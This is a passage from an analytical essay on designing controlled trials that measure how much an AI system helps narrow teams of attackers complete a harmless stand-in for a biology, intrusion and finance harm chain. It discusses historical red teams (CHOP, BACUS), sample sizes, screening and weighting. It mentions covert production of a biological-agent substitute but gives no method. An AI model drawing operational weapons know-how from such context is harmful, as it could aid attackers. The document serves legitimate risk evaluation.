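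According to the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), CHOP participants received no classified information about the American system and used commercial software, standard tools and ordinary electronics. They often built what they designed, and in several cases it was flight-tested. By 2003, CHOP had completed more than a dozen missions, each with different people.

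Using new people each time is the simplest way to stop a stripped team from becoming expert. Anyone who had spent one mission learning to defeat missile defences would have been a poor choice for the next.

The Defense Science Board regarded the experiments as successful but wasn't sure they had much impact on the missile-defence programme. It doesn't say how a team of experts would have done on the same problems, so the successes don't show how inexperience affected the results. The engineers had no particular country to imitate. A less advanced state would presumably try simple methods, but American officers with engineering degrees may differ from that state's engineers in many other ways. The board warns that red teams playing an adversary can mirror their own side or be too weak to provide an interesting challenge. Leaving out expertise doesn't reduce the first risk, and it increases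 the second.

A similar programme, Space CHOP, started in 1999 and looked for weaknesses in space systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, each mission gave four young Air Force officers four months to find a vulnerability using public information. The officers usually had a background in engineering or physical science but no experience with space systems. Kleiman (2006) reports in *Group chops away at space system's weaknesses* that participants succeeded "more often than not", but he gives no count and was writing for the Air Force laboratory that housed the programme. John Holbrook, who ran it, said it wasn't meant to replace traditional vulnerability assessments.

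The missile-defence agency also had a red team made up entirely of British citizens, who studied the American system from foreign sources and unclassified American ones, without direct contact with the people running it. This team lacked access to information, while the CHOP engineers lacked expertise as well. Organisers can withhold documents from almost anyone, including experts, but they have to recruit differently if they want a team without expertise.

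### Project BACUS

A third precedent, Project BACUS, is sometimes grouped with these two but probably didn't use a stripped team. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, built a small plant in the Nevada desert with commercially available equipment and produced a harmless substitute for a biological agent. *Nevada Test Site*, an analysis by the defence website GlobalSecurity, dates two production runs to 1999 and 2000 and puts the cost at roughly $1 million.

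Officials gave two accounts of the Nevada exercise's purpose. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said the work concerned the "signatures" of biological activity, the traces that might let sensors detect it. International Information Programs (2001), a State Department office, wrote in its summary of the same briefing that the Pentagon wanted to know how easily someone could buy the materials. An exercise can have both purposes, but neither requires participants to lack expertise.

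The team apparently did not lack expertise. Lowy (2001), in *Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax*, describes it as a small group of microbiologists and engineers, who made only a harmless substitute despite the headline. The organisers limited where the team could buy its supplies. Lowy gives the cost as $1.6 million and reports the conclusion that such a group could produce a dangerous quantity without American law enforcement or intelligence agencies noticing. That finding is worrying for detection, but it doesn't show whether people without the training could have run the plant.

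At the briefing, reporters mostly asked whether the Pentagon's biological research complied with the treaty banning biological weapons, and why so much of it had been secret. The secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from BACUS. According to *Nevada Test Site*, it is still not public whether the sensors detected the plant, and neither the briefing nor the press accounts describe any rules about what the team was allowed to know.

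### A trial with eight groups

None of these exercises compared people with a source of help and similar people without it. A test of whether expert panels hide what an AI adds would need that comparison for both panels and narrower teams. For a harm chain that needs biology, computer intrusion and finance, the organisers could use four types of team:

- a full panel, with one specialist from each field;
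- three biologists;
- three intrusion specialists;
- three finance specialists.

Half the teams of each type would have the AI and half would have only public tools, which makes eight groups. Everyone would attempt the same harmless stand-in for the whole chain, with the same time and budget.

The narrow teams have three members so that they can put in as many hours as the panel. If a panel of three competed with a single biologist, it would have both more knowledge and more people, and nobody could tell which had made the difference. The Procter & Gamble trial had this problem because its pairs had both a second field and a second person. Using three biologists does make the team a less realistic stand-in for an attacker working alone.

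The organisers would take the difference in success rates as each type's uplift and then calculate, for each narrow type,

gap = narrow team's uplift − panel's uplift

A positive gap means that the panel understates what the AI does for that kind of attacker. A negative gap means that the panel exaggerates it, perhaps because its members ask better questions. With some invented results, in percentages and percentage points, the calculation looks like this:

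| Team | Without AI | With AI | Uplift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full panel | 50 | 54 | 4 | – |
| Biologists | 5 | 20 | 15 | +11 |
| Intrusion specialists | 5 | 12 | 7 | +3 |
| Finance specialists | 2 | 3 | 1 | −3 |

Here the panel's results miss most of the help that biologists get, come fairly close for intrusion specialists and overstate the help for finance specialists. Asking only whether panels understate uplift, yes or no, would have missed this variation. The organisers should also decide in advance to measure uplift as a difference in success rates. If they use ratios, every narrow team gains more than the panel, including the finance specialists, whose success rate rises by half while the panel's rises by 8%.

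The design still leaves out teams with exactly two of the three skills and teams with none. The two-skill teams matter because, in the earlier probability model, a team that lacked only the financier gained more in absolute terms than the biologist did. Adding the three possible two-skill teams would take six more groups, and adding a team of complete novices would take another two, for a total of 16. This larger trial would also show what each skill contributes by itself, which RAND's cells couldn't.

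### How many teams?

Suppose the AI raises a narrow team's success rate from 5% to 20%. The trial would need about 76 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the 5% significance level. Eight groups would require 608 three-person teams, or 1,824 people. Gupta and colleagues ended up with fewer than 608 usable teams, although most of their recruits needed only a little scientific training. Finding 608 specialists in each of three fields would be much harder.

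The panels would need more than 608 teams, because a rate near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near 5%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 65% takes about 170 teams in each group.

Comparing two uplifts takes even more teams, because the difference between them combines the random error from four groups. If biologists go from 5% to 20% and panels stay at 50%, the difference is 15 points. With 76 teams in each group, the 95% confidence interval would be the estimate plus or minus about 19 points, and the trial would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the difference.

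An 80% chance of detecting that 15-point gap would require about 247 teams per group, or 1,976 across all eight groups. If the AI also raised panels' success from 50% to 55%, the gap would shrink to 10 points and each group would need about 550 teams.

The organisers could reduce these numbers by averaging the three narrow types and putting most of their teams into the two panel groups, where results vary most. About 910 teams would then be enough to detect a 15-point gap. Around 560 of those would have to be full panels, which would be expensive if the study only showed that panels are the wrong tool. Averaging the three types would also hide the differences between biologists and finance specialists in the table above.

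Graded scores help more. With a continuous score, detecting an uplift of half a standard deviation takes about 63 teams in each group, and detecting a gap of that size takes about 126. The organisers could score every step. When a team failed one, they would record the failure and give the team a finished version of that step so it could attempt the next. Only teams that needed no such help would count as completing the chain, but every team would provide evidence about all three fields.

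### Screening for hidden knowledge

A trial like this depends on the biologists not knowing how to break into computers. Degrees and job titles aren't enough to establish that, because people learn about computer security from hobbies, previous jobs and family members.

Failing to screen out a few recruits with cross-domain knowledge can greatly reduce the measured ratio of success with the AI to success without it. Suppose that teams of three biologists with no knowledge of the other fields succeed 1% of the time without the AI and 20% with it, but one team in ten has a member with undetected knowledge of those fields and succeeds half the time either way. The measured rates would be 5.9% and 23%. The uplift would fall only from 19 percentage points to about 17, but the ratio would fall from 20 to about 4. Because each team has three members, only about 3.5% of recruits would need the hidden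 knowledge for one team in ten to be affected.

Randomly assigning teams to work with or without the AI keeps the comparison fair by spreading participants with hidden expertise about evenly between the two groups, but the teams still have broader expertise than their label suggests.

To check that recruits know only one field, researchers can test them in the other two before the trial and ask about past jobs, courses and hobbies. The test should be broad, since a specific question about intrusion could tell a biologist what she will need to look up. Recruits may also underperform on purpose if a low score gets them a well-paid place. One remedy is to pay everyone for the screening and offer those who know too much a place on a different kind of team.

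The organisers should ask recruits again at the end, when they have no reason to hide anything. At Livermore, Dobson and Selden wrote down what they had known about nuclear weapons before they started and any possible leaks they came across during the work. A similar account from each team would let the organisers repeat the analysis without the teams that knew too much. They would have to decide beforehand what counted as too much, because they would otherwise be tempted to exclude teams with inconvenient results.

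### Learning during a long exercise

RAND's black cell learned a good deal of biology in seven weeks. The Livermore physicists had two and a half years to study weapons design and learned far more. Looking back, they divided their progress into three levels of understanding. By the end, they could no longer stand in for people who knew nothing about the subject.

Learning during a trial is a problem only if it wouldn't have happened in a real attempt. An attacker with a year to prepare can spend much of it reading, so a trial that prevented its teams from reading would set the baseline too low. Learning from the organisers, another team or a specialist at lunch is different, because the attacker wouldn't have those sources. Livermore's written exchanges were slow and caused misunderstandings, but they left a complete record of what the committee had told the physicists. An AI trial can get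 much of the same record by logging messages and searches.

The exercise should therefore run for as long as the attacker would have. Where that is impractical, the organisers can at least record each team's progress at the end of each week. If the gap between the groups with and without the AI is narrowing by the last week, the AI may mainly save time, and a longer trial would probably find less uplift. If the gap is still widening, a short trial has understated the uplift. Short knowledge tests during the exercise would show whether the biologists were learning about intrusion themselves or just following the AI's instructions. This matters because people who understand what they are doing can probably keep going after the AI makes a mistake.

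Each person should take part only once, because what people learn from the AI could carry over into a later session without it. Having half the teams work with the AI first and half without it would reduce the problem that practice caused in Meta's hacking trial, but it wouldn't rule out this carryover.

### Talent is not the same as expertise

Frank's answer about the three physicists applies to most people who would volunteer for such a trial. Someone with a doctorate in biology has shown that she can teach herself difficult things, and she may pick up finance faster than a typical attacker. If the panels consist of leading specialists and the narrow teams consist of recent graduates, the two groups will also differ in ability, age and confidence, which could explain any gap in uplift.

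The organisers can prevent this by recruiting specialists in all three fields to the same standard and then drawing lots to decide who joins a panel and who joins a narrow team. If each group has the same number of teams, every biologist has a one in four chance of joining a panel. On average, the biologists on panels would then be as able and as motivated as those on biology teams, and the only systematic difference would be who they worked with.

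Assigning people to teams at random makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make the recruits resemble attackers. Every uplift measured in the trial will be too high for ordinary attackers if talented people get more from an AI than others do, and too low if they need it less. The organisers could recruit at two levels, for example people with doctorates and people with undergraduate degrees, and check whether the gap between panels and narrow teams is similar at both, though this would double the number of groups.

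A quick test of general reasoning before the trial would cost much less. The organisers could use the scores to balance the groups and to see whether more able teams gained more. They could also ask teams to explain their main choices, since Eby and Germain's criticism suggests that able people may pick the route that interests them most rather than the one most likely to work. A bonus for finishing early would discourage teams from doing so.

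### Combining the results

A developer that wants a single figure for the AI's effect has to decide how much each type of team counts. The natural weight is the share of attempts that come from attackers of that type:

average uplift = (panel's share × panel's uplift) + (biologists' share × biologists' uplift) + …

Suppose 10% of attempts come from groups like the full panel, 40% from biologists, 40% from intrusion specialists, and 10% from finance specialists. With the invented results above, the AI would then add 9.3 successes per 100 attempts. If 70% of attempts came from groups like the full panel and 10% from each of the other three, it would add 5.1.

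The earlier table doesn't give each attacker type's share, but whatever the shares are, the average uplift must lie between the smallest and largest figures, 1 and 15 points. A developer could report that range and the uplift for each type, then show how the average changes under several plausible mixes of attackers.

The AI may also change the mix of attackers. If ten biologists would attempt the chain without the AI, we would expect 0.5 successes. If the same ten had the AI, we would expect two, an increase of 1.5. But if the AI made the plan look feasible enough that 30 biologists tried, we would expect six, an increase of 5.5. Fixed weights would leave out most of this added harm. A trial can't measure how many more people would try, because everyone in it has already agreed to make an attempt.

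The weights should also reflect how much damage each type of attacker could do. States may make few attempts, but a success by a well-equipped group could be far worse than one by three biologists. An average that counted only successes would treat the two as equal.

### Cheaper designs

Few developers will recruit 1,824 specialists, so it is worth asking what a smaller trial could still show.

The smallest trial that measures uplift for the whole chain compares one type of narrow team with and without the AI, which takes 152 teams at 76 per group. A developer mainly worried about biologists would learn directly how much the AI helps them. It wouldn't learn whether a panel would have given the same answer, so the trial couldn't show whether past results from panels were misleading.

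Another option is to rotate experts into each other's fields. The biologist, for example, would attempt the intrusion and finance steps, so each specialist provides two attempts by an outsider. If the AI raises an outsider's chance of completing a step from 0.1 to 0.5, about 20 attempts with the AI and 20 without are enough to detect the difference. There are six combinations of specialist and unfamiliar step, so covering them all takes 240 attempts, which 120 specialists could provide.

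Rotation doesn't test the whole chain. The organisers would have to estimate the chance of completing it from the results for separate steps, and that estimate would be very uncertain unless they knew how the steps depend on each other. Nobody in a rotation has to work out which steps the plan needs, or notice that a choice made in biology has ruined the financial part. The results therefore wouldn't show whether an AI was especially good at fitting the parts together.

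Testing a single step takes even fewer people, about 40 for an effect as large as the one above. It suits a developer that already knows which step stops most attackers. Livermore's organisers made a similar choice when they studied weapon design but not how to obtain the nuclear material. Their result was clear, but it covered the easier part of the problem. A developer that tested the wrong step could find a large uplift that made little difference to the whole chain, or find none even though the AI was removing the main obstacle at another step.

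| Design | Rough size | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Eight groups, to compare the uplifts | 1,976 teams | Attackers with two skills or none |
| Eight groups, to detect uplift in each narrow type | 608 teams | A reliable comparison with panels |
| One narrow type, with and without the AI | 152 teams | Any comparison with panels or other attackers |
| Experts rotated through unfamiliar steps | 120 people | Planning across fields, and links between steps |
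| One step, with and without the AI | 40 people | Everything else in the chain |

The first three rows assume that the AI raises a narrow team's success rate from 5% to 20%, and the last two rows assume that it raises an outsider's chance of succeeding at one step from 10% to 50%. Detecting smaller effects would require many more people in every row.

A developer can also use the small designs to prepare for a larger one. It could start with a rotation, find the steps where outsiders gain most from the AI, and then run narrow teams through a chain that includes those steps. A pilot would also show whether the baseline is near 5%. Hong and colleagues' organisers badly overestimated their baseline, and a similar mistake could leave a trial of several hundred teams with too few successes to compare.
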